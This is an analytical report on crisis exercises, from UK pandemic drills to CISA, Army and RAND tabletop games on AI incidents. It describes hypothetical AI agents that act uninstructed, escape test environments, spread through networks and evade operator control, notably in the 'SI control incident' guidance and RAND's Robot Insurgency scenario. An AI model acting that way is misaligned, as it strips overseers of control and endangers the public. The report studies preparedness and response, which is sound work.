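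The lack of an owner and a budget explains the record better. Nobody was responsible for carrying out the actions from Alice. The Readiness Board was responsible for those from Cygnus, but in August 2017 Hammond warned the National Security Adviser that the programme lacked resources. In Wales, the equivalent board appears to have waited for the British board to update the 2011 national flu strategy, which the British board never did. In Northern Ireland, an internal email of November 2019 described the branch responsible for emergency planning as "not fit for purpose" after years of underinvestment. The covering letter to the Crimson Contagion report asked recipients to "collectively work through the key findings", but did not make anyone responsible for a particular finding.

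Political choices lay behind the shortage of staff and money. From late 2018, the British government moved emergency planners to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal. In January 2019, Hammond's unit paused all work except Yellowhammer and a few essential activities. The pandemic boards in Scotland and Northern Ireland also suspended meetings or work. But the Readiness Board had already missed its original deadline, and Hallett concludes that it would have finished late even without Yellowhammer. For years, the government had put more immediate demands ahead of pandemic work. One official counted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that had forced the Cabinet Office to shift its priorities.

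South Korea and Taiwan, which had already experienced outbreaks of MERS and SARS, responded quickly to COVID-19. South Korea had built laboratory networks and isolation capacity in the years between. These countries differ from Britain in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that a real outbreak persuades politicians to spend money more readily than a report on an imaginary one does. An exercise can identify what a country needs, but someone still has to persuade the government to fund it.

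### Preparations that helped

Some of the work helped. Cygnus players had listed laws that would obstruct a response, and officials later drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill. When COVID-19 arrived, the government adapted that draft into its emergency coronavirus legislation, which passed through the Commons in days. This is the best-documented link between a British exercise and the response to the pandemic. It shows that preparation saved drafting time, but not that the resulting powers were the right ones. Officials had also completed some of the work on managing excess deaths.

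Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister during the preparations for a no-deal Brexit, told the inquiry that Yellowhammer had made Britain "match fit" for the pandemic. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy, learned more about supply chains and built up stocks of critical medicines. Hallett accepts that there were benefits but says the system could prepare for one emergency only by stopping work on another.

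Testing, isolation, border controls and extra hospital capacity came up repeatedly in exercises between 2003 and 2016, and officials often responded with new documents and processes. Hallett blames bureaucracy and the loss of institutional memory as well as resources. Spare hospital capacity costs money every year, whereas a draft bill needs only a few lawyers and can be kept until it is needed. But cost doesn't explain why nobody finished updating the 2011 flu strategy, which was also desk work.

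Nobody can say how many lives better follow-up would have saved. Hallett's view that the UK would have been "far better prepared" is based on extensive evidence, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. The health-service exercises held shortly before a terrorist attack, described earlier, also suggest that follow-up helps, because responders credited them with exposing faults that their organisations fixed in time.

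### Exercise Pegasus and the new rules

Hallett recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with outside experts to challenge its design. She also said governments should publish a report within three months of each civil emergency exercise, unless national security prevents it, and within six months an action plan that states which body will take each step. These deadlines address what went wrong after Alice and Cygnus. Anyone designing an AI exercise also has to decide how to track corrections.

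The first big test was Exercise Pegasus in autumn 2025, the largest pandemic simulation in British history. Every government department took part, along with the devolved governments, local resilience forums and outside organisations, according to HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy*. The scenario used a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Players worked through its emergence, containment and mitigation on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, as Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025) records. Pegasus corrected two weaknesses of Cygnus by using a disease other than flu and giving players a chance to contain it before it spread widely.

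Other weaknesses have lasted. Before Pegasus, 17 local resilience forums gave feedback on a preparatory tabletop exercise called Solaris. They complained of "inconsistent guidance" and "resource challenges", according to *Pandemic pandemonium* in The MJ, a local government magazine. Local responders had said much the same during Cygnus nine years earlier.

The government used early findings from Pegasus in the strategy it published in March 2026, which replaced the one from 2011. National Health Executive reports that the measures include a draft bill covering many kinds of pathogen, better services for mass testing and contact tracing, and larger stocks of laboratory chemicals and equipment. HEFMA puts the investment behind the strategy at around £1 billion. If the government spends it as planned, the testing services would fill one of the largest gaps COVID-19 exposed.

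Outsiders have had to wait longer for the findings themselves. According to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 15th January 2026* (2026), the government planned a fourth phase of Pegasus, on recovery, for summer 2026 and promised the report for the following winter. The government could still come close to meeting Hallett's three-month deadline if it runs from the end of the whole exercise, but councils and care providers would receive the full findings from the first three phases more than a year after taking part.

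## What have AI companies and governments rehearsed together?

The joint AI exercises with the most public documentation are two that CISA held in 2024 and two that the US Army held in 2025 and 2026. CISA's exercises dealt with cyber-attacks involving AI systems and led to a playbook for sharing information about such attacks. The Army used its exercises mainly to look for AI tools to adopt. None of the four centred on an AI system acting outside its operator's control, although several companies had such incidents in 2026. Other joint exercises may have taken place without publicity.

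### CISA's exercises in Reston and San Francisco

CISA ran both exercises through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership for planning and exercising with companies. The first was the four-hour session in Reston in June 2024. FedScoop's *CISA leads its first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reported that 15 companies and several foreign cyber-defence agencies attended. CISA named 13 of the companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the chip-maker Nvidia. At least five of the 13 were security vendors. The FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Departments of Defense and Justice also took part. CISA's list does not name Google or Anthropic, although it ends with "other leading technology firms".

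The players worked through a cyber-security incident involving an AI-enabled system and discussed how they would share information and coordinate their response. CISA did not release the details at the time but later published the scenario. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the organisers wanted to learn how companies would handle an AI incident that unfolds in several stages, what information companies and the government could usefully exchange, and where their response plans fell short. Clayton Romans, an associate director at JCDC, told Axios that the incident involved "threats we are seeing now".

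Romans said the exercise helped CISA work out whom to contact at the companies, and the companies whom to contact in government. This is its most concrete result, though a modest one. Players in Cyber Storm IX had lacked such contacts two months earlier. But only the organisations that took part gained them, and they go out of date as people change jobs.

Other accounts of the session are much vaguer. A participant from the network-equipment maker Cisco concluded that collaboration, trust and good information-sharing protocols matter, and that attackers will increasingly target the open-source models and software libraries that AI systems depend on. These points are hard to dispute, but none identifies a fault that someone then had to fix.

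Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the second exercise in San Francisco in September 2024. It simulated an incident in financial services. By then JCDC had drafted its playbook, and the participants tested it. They included companies that use AI to run critical infrastructure, whereas CISA had named no banks, hospitals or power companies among the participants in Reston. CISA says about 150 specialists took part across the two exercises. If few people attended both, the second was roughly twice the size of the first.

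The purpose had also changed, from discovering problems to testing a plan. Testing a draft should show which parts confused people or failed to cover the situation. When CISA launched the finished playbook, it said the two exercises had helped refine it but did not identify any resulting changes. Its page about the series includes the Reston scenario but no after-action report on either exercise, although CISA did publish one on Cyber Storm IX. Without a list of the faults that the AI exercises exposed, no auditor can count how many CISA and the companies have corrected.

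### Disagreement among the players

Some participants told Axios that a cyber-attack on an AI-enabled system would require a different playbook from a typical hack. Another participant, josephtlucas, doubted this in *Thoughts*. He sees AI as a technique that people in health care, finance and cyber-security will each apply in their own work, and he expects those fields' existing procedures to be robust enough to adapt, even to a faster pace.

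He has a good case for the kind of incident that CISA chose. If an intruder breaks into an AI company and copies customer records, the company must respond in much the same way as any other victim. His argument is weaker when the harm comes from the model's own behaviour, which a developer cannot simply patch. He was giving a first impression of a session about cyber-attacks, and he thought further exercises should explore the question.

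He also objected to the organisers' question on more practical grounds, arguing that "information sharing" is too broad a problem to solve in one go. A cloud provider, a company selling access to a model and a security vendor have different data and different reasons to disclose it. Government agencies, such as the Department of Justice and the Department of Defense, also have different powers and aims. A collaborative group may include a company's customers, suppliers and competitors. A developer might willingly tell CISA about a weakness in its model's safeguards but hesitate to mention it in front of a rival.

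He proposed starting by asking what each organisation lacks and what it would gain from having it. He suspected that the means of sharing already exist and that companies hold back because the risks appear to outweigh the benefits. Fear of legal claims slowed reports in Cyber Storm IX, which supports his view. If he is right, another reporting channel will make little difference unless using it also becomes less risky or more rewarding. He still thought CISA had run the exercise very well, and he wanted more of them. He had also supported JCDC's work on AI from early on.

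### The 2025 playbook

CISA published the playbook in January 2025 as the "AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook", a title that describes its scope more accurately than the draft title, "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook". It gives JCDC's partners guidance on sharing information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. It also explains what CISA may do with that information, an explanation that players in Cyber Storm IX had lacked.

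Suppose a bank's fraud-detection model starts approving payments it should block, and the bank's engineers suspect somebody has tampered with it. The steps below show how the procedure would work in this case, following the fact sheet on the playbook by CISA (2025).

1. The bank tells JCDC what it has seen. CISA urges partners to share early and often, so the bank should not wait until it has a full explanation.
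2. The bank can also submit the details through CISA's web form, which is encrypted. If it does, it should email a JCDC representative as well, so that somebody knows to look for the report.
3. CISA triages the report, meaning that it judges how urgent the matter is, and analyses it.
4. Where the case calls for it, CISA adds information from other sources, discusses the evidence with other analysts or brings in more partners. It may also publish what it has learned.

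Every step the bank takes is voluntary. Early reports are also more likely to contain mistakes, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to delay them. The playbook's stated purposes all concern exchanging information, and none concerns who may decide to suspend a model. If the players in the hospital session described earlier had followed the procedure perfectly, the ministry and the developer would have shared a better understanding of the break-ins but still disagreed about who could switch the model off.

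The playbook is also of limited use when there has been no attack. CISA designed both exercises and the playbook around security incidents, in which somebody tampers with an AI system or exploits a weakness in it, so loss of control is largely outside their scope. A developer whose model had disobeyed its instructions could still report any damage to other people's computers as a cyber-security incident. But the playbook would give the developer little help with its most important questions, such as whether the model is still active somewhere and whether it is safe to restart.

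CISA promised to update the playbook regularly, but it does not appear to have published a revision, and no company appears to have described using the playbook in a real incident. In September 2025, eight months after publication, CISA's web page about the exercises still listed the playbook as forthcoming. This is weak evidence of neglect, but CISA would probably have noticed the error if it had been actively training companies to use the playbook.

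This kind of sharing also depends on a law whose future is uncertain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that monitor networks for threats in ways that might otherwise break wiretapping rules, and it supports their sharing of information with one another and the government. As of November 2026, it was due to expire the following month, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The article also says the task force, a group of advisers to President Trump, had discussed how to encourage banks, power companies and other critical businesses to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. The administration therefore seems to accept that liability is an obstacle to disclosure.

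It is less clear who would organise a third exercise. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that public discussions of the task force have left out CISA, and that experts expect the task force to have more difficulty working with critical infrastructure companies as a result. CISA brought these companies into its second exercise. The agency still does some work on AI, and helped write federal guidance on AI incidents in October 2026. But if the task force takes over relations with AI developers, someone will have to make sure it inherits the contacts from the Reston and San Francisco exercises.

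### The Army's exercises

The Army's two exercises had more senior players and a different aim. In September 2025, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll hosted about 15 chief executives whose companies were together worth more than $15 trillion. That session launched Project ARIA, a programme to bring AI into the Army quickly. According to the U.S. Army, the programme has three parts: supplying AI models to troops in the field, automating planning and budgeting, and using AI to manage supply chains. None of these is a plan for responding to an AI incident.

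The second exercise, on 27 April 2026, more closely resembled an emergency. The 14 executives came from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank, helped design and moderate the exercise. In the scenario, set during a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific, an adversary used AI to attack Army networks continuously and adapted its methods faster than human defenders could respond.

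The organisers asked participants to identify existing AI tools that would give defenders an advantage, and to consider how to overcome the weaknesses of old and incompatible networks. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the aim was to find capabilities that could help "today" rather than to write new requirements. The scenario could also have supported a demanding test of emergency response. Players might have had to decide who could let an AI agent disconnect part of a military network without waiting for a human officer. They might have discovered that the adversary was using a model from one of the participating companies, which would then have held logs that the Army urgently needed. The Army's account does not mention decisions of this kind.

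The companies therefore attended as potential suppliers, which affects how they behave. In an exercise about an incident at a developer, the company has to consider admitting faults and perhaps giving up revenue, whereas in the Army's exercise it could only gain by describing what its products do well. Still, the event seems to have been more than a sales meeting. Participants also examined policies that hinder the use of AI across the Army, and Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who commands Army Cyber Command, left with 19 points for improvement, none of them a specific product. He spoke of the differences between human, machine and organisational speed, a problem that would also arise in an emergency.

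The Army's account does not describe any of the 19 points, but outsiders could check the Army's target of trying out promising tools within 30 to 90 days, or by late July 2026. Meeting it would show that the exercise had sped up adoption, but not that the Army and the companies could manage an emergency together.

### Drills inside the companies

AI developers also rehearse without the government. The Axios report *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) says that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been working through what might follow a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely event is a large cyber-attack that cuts off banking, internet access or even power and water. It could begin with AI agents escaping from a company's internal test environment or with somebody misusing a model already on the market. Many industry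 insiders told Axios in October 2026 that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. This shows how worried they are, but it isn't a forecast with a track record.

Most of this planning concerns politics. The executives assume that Democrats in Congress would move quickly to shut down AI, and the companies are trying to educate members of Congress beforehand to influence the laws that follow. Companies have an obvious interest in this, and lawmakers who understand the technology may write better laws. But the planning prepares lobbyists and senior executives rather than the engineers on duty. In the hospital session, it might help a chief executive explain to legislators why ambulance dispatchers lost their software, though it would not help the head of security decide whether to switch the model off.

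OpenAI told Axios that it "conducts preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", and that it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. These sound like tabletop exercises, but OpenAI did not specify which teams take part, whether government officials have ever joined them or whether anyone has practised shutting down a model. Anthropic declined to comment, which is not evidence about how much it practises.

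### New guidance on AI agents that break their instructions

In October 2026, the federal government advised AI developers to rehearse the kind of incident that CISA's exercises had left out. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), NSA and CISA, contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, which are systems that act by themselves in pursuit of a goal. Its recommendations include running drills and simulations that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. NIST contributed through its centre for evaluating AI models, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

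The agencies want companies to prepare for what they call an "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies must now use instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on a task or the measures that keep humans in charge. The term is broader than loss of control because it includes cases where an engineer can stop the agent at once. The agencies also want companies to prepare for near-misses, which are events that could foreseeably have become control incidents but did not.

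"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act. The agencies therefore do not treat instructions that a criminal hides in a web page, and that the agent obeys, as the cause of a control incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes a control incident, in which an AI system is the source, from a cyber-security incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target. One event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's network uninstructed. A control incident can also involve no hacking, and the agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and movements of machinery.

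The distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply in an emergency, when engineers may not yet know whether an attacker is directing the agent. They need the logs to find out, and a careless shutdown can destroy evidence. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies therefore advise companies to set shutdown policies in advance and to preserve the model and its test environment as far as an investigation requires. A company could practise both in an internal drill.

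Some of the other practices can only be tested with outsiders. For example, the agencies want developers to give affected third parties a way to report problems. A company can test its own monitoring alone, but it cannot learn whether a hospital's network staff would find the right contact unless someone outside the company tries to do so. The guidance on drills does not specify that officials or potential victims should take part.

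Developers should report cyber-security incidents to CISA where the law requires it, and the agencies also invite them to send information about control incidents and near-misses to NIST's centre and the NSA. If an AI agent broke into a hospital, the hospital might report the intrusion to CISA while the developer reported the agent's behaviour to the other two. Unless the three bodies compared their reports quickly, officials could treat these as separate events, as players did in the first Cyber Storm exercise. Only an exercise that included all three, a developer and a victim could test whether they would do this.

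## What did officials do in simulated AI crises?

More than a year before federal agencies advised AI companies to rehearse for agents that break their instructions, officials and analysts were playing out such an emergency in games at RAND, a non-profit American research organisation. The players advise an imaginary US President on crises during the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, although researchers disagree about the definition. Their discussions are useful evidence of what officials would want in a crisis and find they lacked, but much weaker evidence of what a real government would do.

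### Two hours as the President's advisers

RAND calls the format "Day After", a name taken from one of its older methods. RAND's researchers think that AGI's effects are so uncertain that governments are unlikely to deal with them mainly through laws passed in advance, and that policy will take shape in response to particular crises. If they are right, it helps to find out early what officials will wish they had when a crisis comes.

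*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that requires no preparation from players. Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the President in an emergency. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. Players speak for the interests of their assigned post but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

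In the first turn, an expert briefs the committee on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and takes questions. The players discuss what the United States should aim for, weigh the options their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend a course of action to the President. In the second turn, the expert reports new developments, which usually make the crisis worse, and the players advise the President again. Then the facilitator asks them to judge their first recommendations with hindsight. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to identify what could have prevented it.

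Notetakers record the issues that the players' advice depends on, the capabilities they want the government to have, and the playbooks they think somebody should write, whether the players state these outright or only imply them. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario and write an after-action report. The exercise is meant to discover these things, since the players have no existing plan to test.

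The short format lets RAND repeat a scenario with many groups. By October 2025 it had run 52 sessions on nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven, who works on the series. He counts more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a session. Shamir and colleagues used the same method for the German, Dutch and French sessions described earlier.

### The Robot Insurgency scenario

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months starting in spring 2025, each time with different players. The game opens in late 2025 or early 2026, after a cyber-attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The attack hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power supplies. RAND calls such computer-controlled machinery "cyber-physical systems". There are reports of similar attacks around the world, and American intelligence agencies cannot say who is responsible.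 The committee has to advise the President on how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

A week later in the game, the agencies confirm that AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by this point. The second turn comes close to what Stix and colleagues call a "strict" loss of control. The first turn is more instructive because the committee can still affect the outcome but does not know who it is dealing with.

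### Why one response ruled out another

Players in all four runs discussed who was behind the attack, because their advice depended on the answer. If it was China, they would consider the attack an act of war and want a forceful response that would also prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was an AI agent acting on its own, they would need China's help within days to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

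The United States could hardly do all of this at once. If the President sent forces towards Taiwan while American officials were asking China to join them in isolating data centres, Chinese leaders would probably conclude that Washington blamed them. If he first asked China for help and China had in fact launched the attack, he would have given it time to prepare its next move.

Smith and colleagues describe the preferred responses as mutually incompatible, but the conflict they spell out is between fighting China and working with it. The responses to terrorists and to a rogue AI both call for Chinese cooperation, so an American government that could not tell these two apart could still begin by contacting Beijing. The committee therefore first needs to know whether the Chinese government was responsible. Players in all four runs wanted a back channel to China for rogue AI emergencies, which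 could also help answer that question, though a guilty government would deny responsibility.

Waiting for proof would also be risky. Players in every run worried about further attacks, and said that uncertainty about them would push them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. They therefore looked for "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber-defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

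The "no regret" label fits the first and third suggestions better than the second. Isolating a data centre makes sense whoever the attacker is, but it also cuts off every hospital and bank that relies on its servers. The players said they could not estimate the wider social and economic effects of the emergency measures they favoured. "No regret" can therefore mean only that they would not regret the choice after learning who the attacker was, though they might regret it for other reasons.

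### A shutdown that depends on companies

In all four runs, players wanted to switch off the machines most likely to cause harm but doubted that the government could do it. To order a targeted shutdown, the committee needed a list of the systems the attack could reach and who operated them, which it did not have. For infrastructure, players fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, which covers broad areas of the economy but does not identify specific facilities to disconnect, such as individual pumping stations.

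Even with a list, the government would depend on the companies that make, sell and operate the machines. Many robots come from abroad, so some of these companies would be outside US jurisdiction. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, because an attacker who controls the software could ignore a command sent through it. In two runs, players raised concerns about security and civil rights. A switch that lets the government stop every delivery robot in a city would be an attractive target for criminals and would give officials considerable power.

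The committee also needed companies' help to understand the incident. Players noted that most people with AI expertise work in the private sector, and that the government would have to ask the owners of affected networks how the agents were behaving. Some wanted the government to build its own team to analyse AI models quickly, while others preferred a standing arrangement with the AI developers. The ministry in the hospital session had the same problem on a small scale.

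In the second turn, players in every run wanted to attack the rogue agents. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area. They also recommended large-scale coordination with companies and other countries. But players in only one run made what may be the most important practical point, that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks this coordination would rely on.

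### Four other crises

Viral Uplift is the scenario closest to the pandemic exercises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, the accidental release of a virus designed with AI causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. Both would be just as useful against a natural outbreak, so the government could justify them without settling either dispute.

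RAND ran its Societal Warfare game seven times between June 2025 and April 2026, according to its report *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*. The scenario begins with a Chinese propaganda campaign that exploits American anger about AI, especially about lost jobs and safety, and ends in physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference quickly enough to respond. They also worried that state and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

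RAND also reports that players found that hostile messages succeed because their audiences already distrust the government and AI companies. This may well be true, but the game could not establish it, because nobody played the public and RAND's scenario determined what the public believed.

Cyber Surprise produced the most aggressive advice. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the technology and growth newsletter Faster, Please!, summarises six sessions that RAND held in 2025. In the scenario, American intelligence learns that China has built an AI system called LING MAO, which can repair weaknesses in software, and US agencies begin to lose their long-standing access to Chinese networks. Over the following week, cyber-attacks hit American banks, factories and telecommunications, and disrupt Taiwan as a typhoon approaches. The evidence points to China but is not conclusive, and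 the attacker could also be a third party or the Chinese system acting outside its operators' control.

Many players wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use their access to it while they still had it, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model. They argued for this without knowing who had attacked the United States, what LING MAO could do, or how far comparable American models had progressed. If LING MAO had escaped its operators, China might have been trying to contain it, and American sabotage could have made that harder.

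In the Two Moonshots scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has already built AGI and asks the government for direct support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how players divided across six runs of the exercise. Those who mainly feared falling behind China wanted to slow the Chinese programme or speed up the American one. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

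Both groups needed to know whether the company's claim was true and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Players often favoured helping AI companies with investment and looser energy regulation, and identified ways to give them access to sensitive or even classified data. Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive lead also tended to favour bypassing normal government procedures. A company that wanted public money and classified data would have good reason to encourage that belief, so it is more important to check its claims independently.

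### Members of Congress against a simulated Beijing

On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, held a similar exercise with members of two House of Representatives committees, one on homeland security and one on competition with China. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) names five participants, including the Republican Michael McCaul and the Democrat Shri Thanedar. Reporters had to leave before play began, so most of what outsiders know comes from the organisers and participants.

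The scenario begins in summer 2027. China holds a huge military exercise that effectively cuts Taiwan off, and American intelligence suspects Chinese hackers of attacking the ports, railways and airports that US forces would need. The politicians had to decide which networks to defend first and how closely to work with the companies that run them, and judge whether moving troops would deter China or escalate the crisis.

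An AI agent called Red Kraken played China. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, its designers trained it on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved AI or data, such as logistics software and misinformation. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

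In the first of three moves, the American team spread its defences between the two groups of targets, while Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. The politicians then protected the main transport hubs but left commercial services exposed. The agent attacked ports again, along with the software that connects shippers to their customers. By the third move, it was targeting undefended AI systems for planning cargo, to corrupt the information used in American decisions.

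Nobody knows what Beijing would have done, so CSIS had nothing to compare the agent's imitation with. It still concludes that the exercise demonstrated how effectively a trained agent can imitate Beijing. The rules also explain part of the agent's success, because it attacked after the American team had placed its defences and took their placement into account. As an invented example, suppose each side has 20 tokens and the defenders put two on each of the ten targets. The attacker can win any target with five tokens, so it wins four of them. If the defenders move tokens to the ports, other targets take fewer tokens to win. Under these rules, an attacker who moves second will always find a gap, even without training in Chinese doctrine.

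The politicians' choices are better evidence, although they come from a single game. They defended the hubs but overlooked the commercial services on which the hubs depend, and a real government could plausibly make the same mistake. Their conclusions are harder to connect to the game. McCaul told participants before play that China was three to five months behind the United States in AI. In a statement included in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), he said that China was "no longer months behind us". The game could not have supported either estimate, because its designers decided beforehand what their simulated China could do.

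CSIS also used the exercise to argue for new legislation and funding, including money for more games with AI agents and a long-term renewal of the 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. The case for renewing the law is good, but it rests on the real experience of companies that hesitate to report attacks, and one afternoon of token play adds little to it.

### What recurred across the scenarios

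The players' attitude to China varied with the scenario. In Robot Insurgency they wanted a back channel, in Cyber Surprise many wanted sabotage, and in Two Moonshots they split. Different people played each game, which may account for some of the difference. But the Cyber Surprise players also had a reason to strike immediately, because access was about to disappear, while the Robot Insurgency players had a reason to cooperate, because the infection was worldwide. Cyber Surprise alone therefore doesn't show that American officials are inclined to escalate in an AI crisis.

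RAND wrote doubt about who was responsible into the scenarios for Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise and Societal Warfare, so its recurrence is not evidence of how often a real crisis would begin this way. Players in Robot Insurgency treated attribution as the key to choosing a response, whereas many in Cyber Surprise were ready to act without it. Better attribution would be of limited use to a committee that felt it could not wait for the answer.

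Calls for playbooks also recur, but that is almost inevitable because RAND tells its notetakers to listen for playbooks that players want or imply. The specific gaps are more informative than the general demand. The missing pieces include a plan for shutting down particular machines and a way to check a company's claim to have built AGI, which are different tasks that different people would have to carry out.

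The most convincing common finding is that the government could not judge the technology for itself. Players lacked the means to solve three quite different problems: analysing a rogue agent, measuring a Chinese system and verifying an American company's announcement. RAND also ran 26 sessions of games on economic disruption with players from government, business and civil society. Its report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, similarly recommended that governments evaluate advanced AI independently of what companies report about themselves. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, by another RAND team (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), also called for more AI expertise in government.

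All of this comes from one institution, though, and some of its reports draw on the same sessions. For example, the Business and Civil Society scenario appears in both the economic report and RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, which covers 26 games from overlapping dates. Adding up the reports' totals would probably count some games twice.

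### What four runs can prove

Even when players in all four Robot Insurgency runs raise the same point, four runs are too few to show that nearly any group of officials would. Suppose the four groups were drawn at random from all the groups that might one day face this crisis, and that 40 percent of those groups would raise the point. The chance that all four would raise it is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 percent, and it would be lower still if the share were smaller. The usual two-sided 95 percent confidence interval therefore rules out only shares below about 40 percent.

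The same calculation for points that came up in fewer runs gives very wide ranges.

| Point that players raised | Runs out of four | Share of all groups consistent with this result |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt that the government could shut down dangerous machines | 4 | 40 to 100 percent |
| Need for a back channel to China | 4 | 40 to 100 percent |
| How the public would respond | 2 | 7 to 93 percent |
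| Rogue agents may have compromised communications | 1 | 1 to 81 percent |

The ranges overlap too much to tell from the counts which concerns are more common. Ten unanimous runs would raise the lower limit from 40 to about 69 percent, and raising it to 90 percent would take 36.

These figures are also too generous, because the participants were not chosen at random and the runs were not independent. RAND first invited offices that dealt with AI policy, then agencies with national security responsibilities, and then people who had shown an interest in AI or been recommended by earlier invitees. Such people are probably more worried about AI than the average cabinet member. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs to sharpen the discussion. That is sensible when the aim is to generate ideas, but it means earlier groups influenced what later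 ones discussed.

Most of the players were not officials either. Of the 50 players across the four runs, 17 were current or former government principals or staff and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth run was a current or former official, while the third run had one such official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior. The other series had similar mixtures. In Societal Warfare, law students played some of the President's advisers.

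Such different groups may have agreed because the problems are obvious to anyone who thinks about the crisis for two hours, whatever their experience, or because the scenario led them all to the same conclusions. There is good reason to suspect the second explanation. In RAND's own summary of the first turn, the government struggles to attribute the attack and considers whether to shut down digital systems, and these became the two main subjects of the findings. RAND also wrote the options, ran the discussion and interpreted the notes.

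The research team acknowledges it chose to emphasise loss of control. Several donors to the RAND centre behind the games, including the investor Jaan Tallinn, also support work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings, and nothing in the report suggests otherwise. Still, people with different concerns might have written other scenarios and identified other needs.

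None of this matters much for claims that a single example can prove. If a former deputy secretary cannot say how the government would shut down a fleet of imported robots, at least one experienced person does not know, and a lawyer can check whether an answer exists. The same applies to the missing list of vulnerable machines. RAND did not name the Department of Homeland Security among the agencies whose current officials it invited, so someone at CISA, which is part of that department, might have had a better list. A few phone calls would settle this more reliably than another 30 runs.

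The games cannot show how often a real committee would choose to attack China, or whether any of the proposed capabilities would help. To explore the second question, Smith and colleagues suggest that they may give players in future runs the ability to attribute the attack quickly, or a draft playbook to criticise. If only some groups received the attribution, RAND could compare the groups' decisions to learn whether better information changes players' advice, though not whether that advice would work.

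### The empty chair

Nobody in Robot Insurgency played an AI developer or a robot manufacturer, and the groups that Smith and colleagues list do not include company employees. The players could therefore learn that they would need companies, but not what the companies would do. A manufacturer might have said that it could stop its machines in ten minutes, or that it could not reach half of them. A developer might have recognised the agents as its own model, or refused to hand over its logs without a court order.

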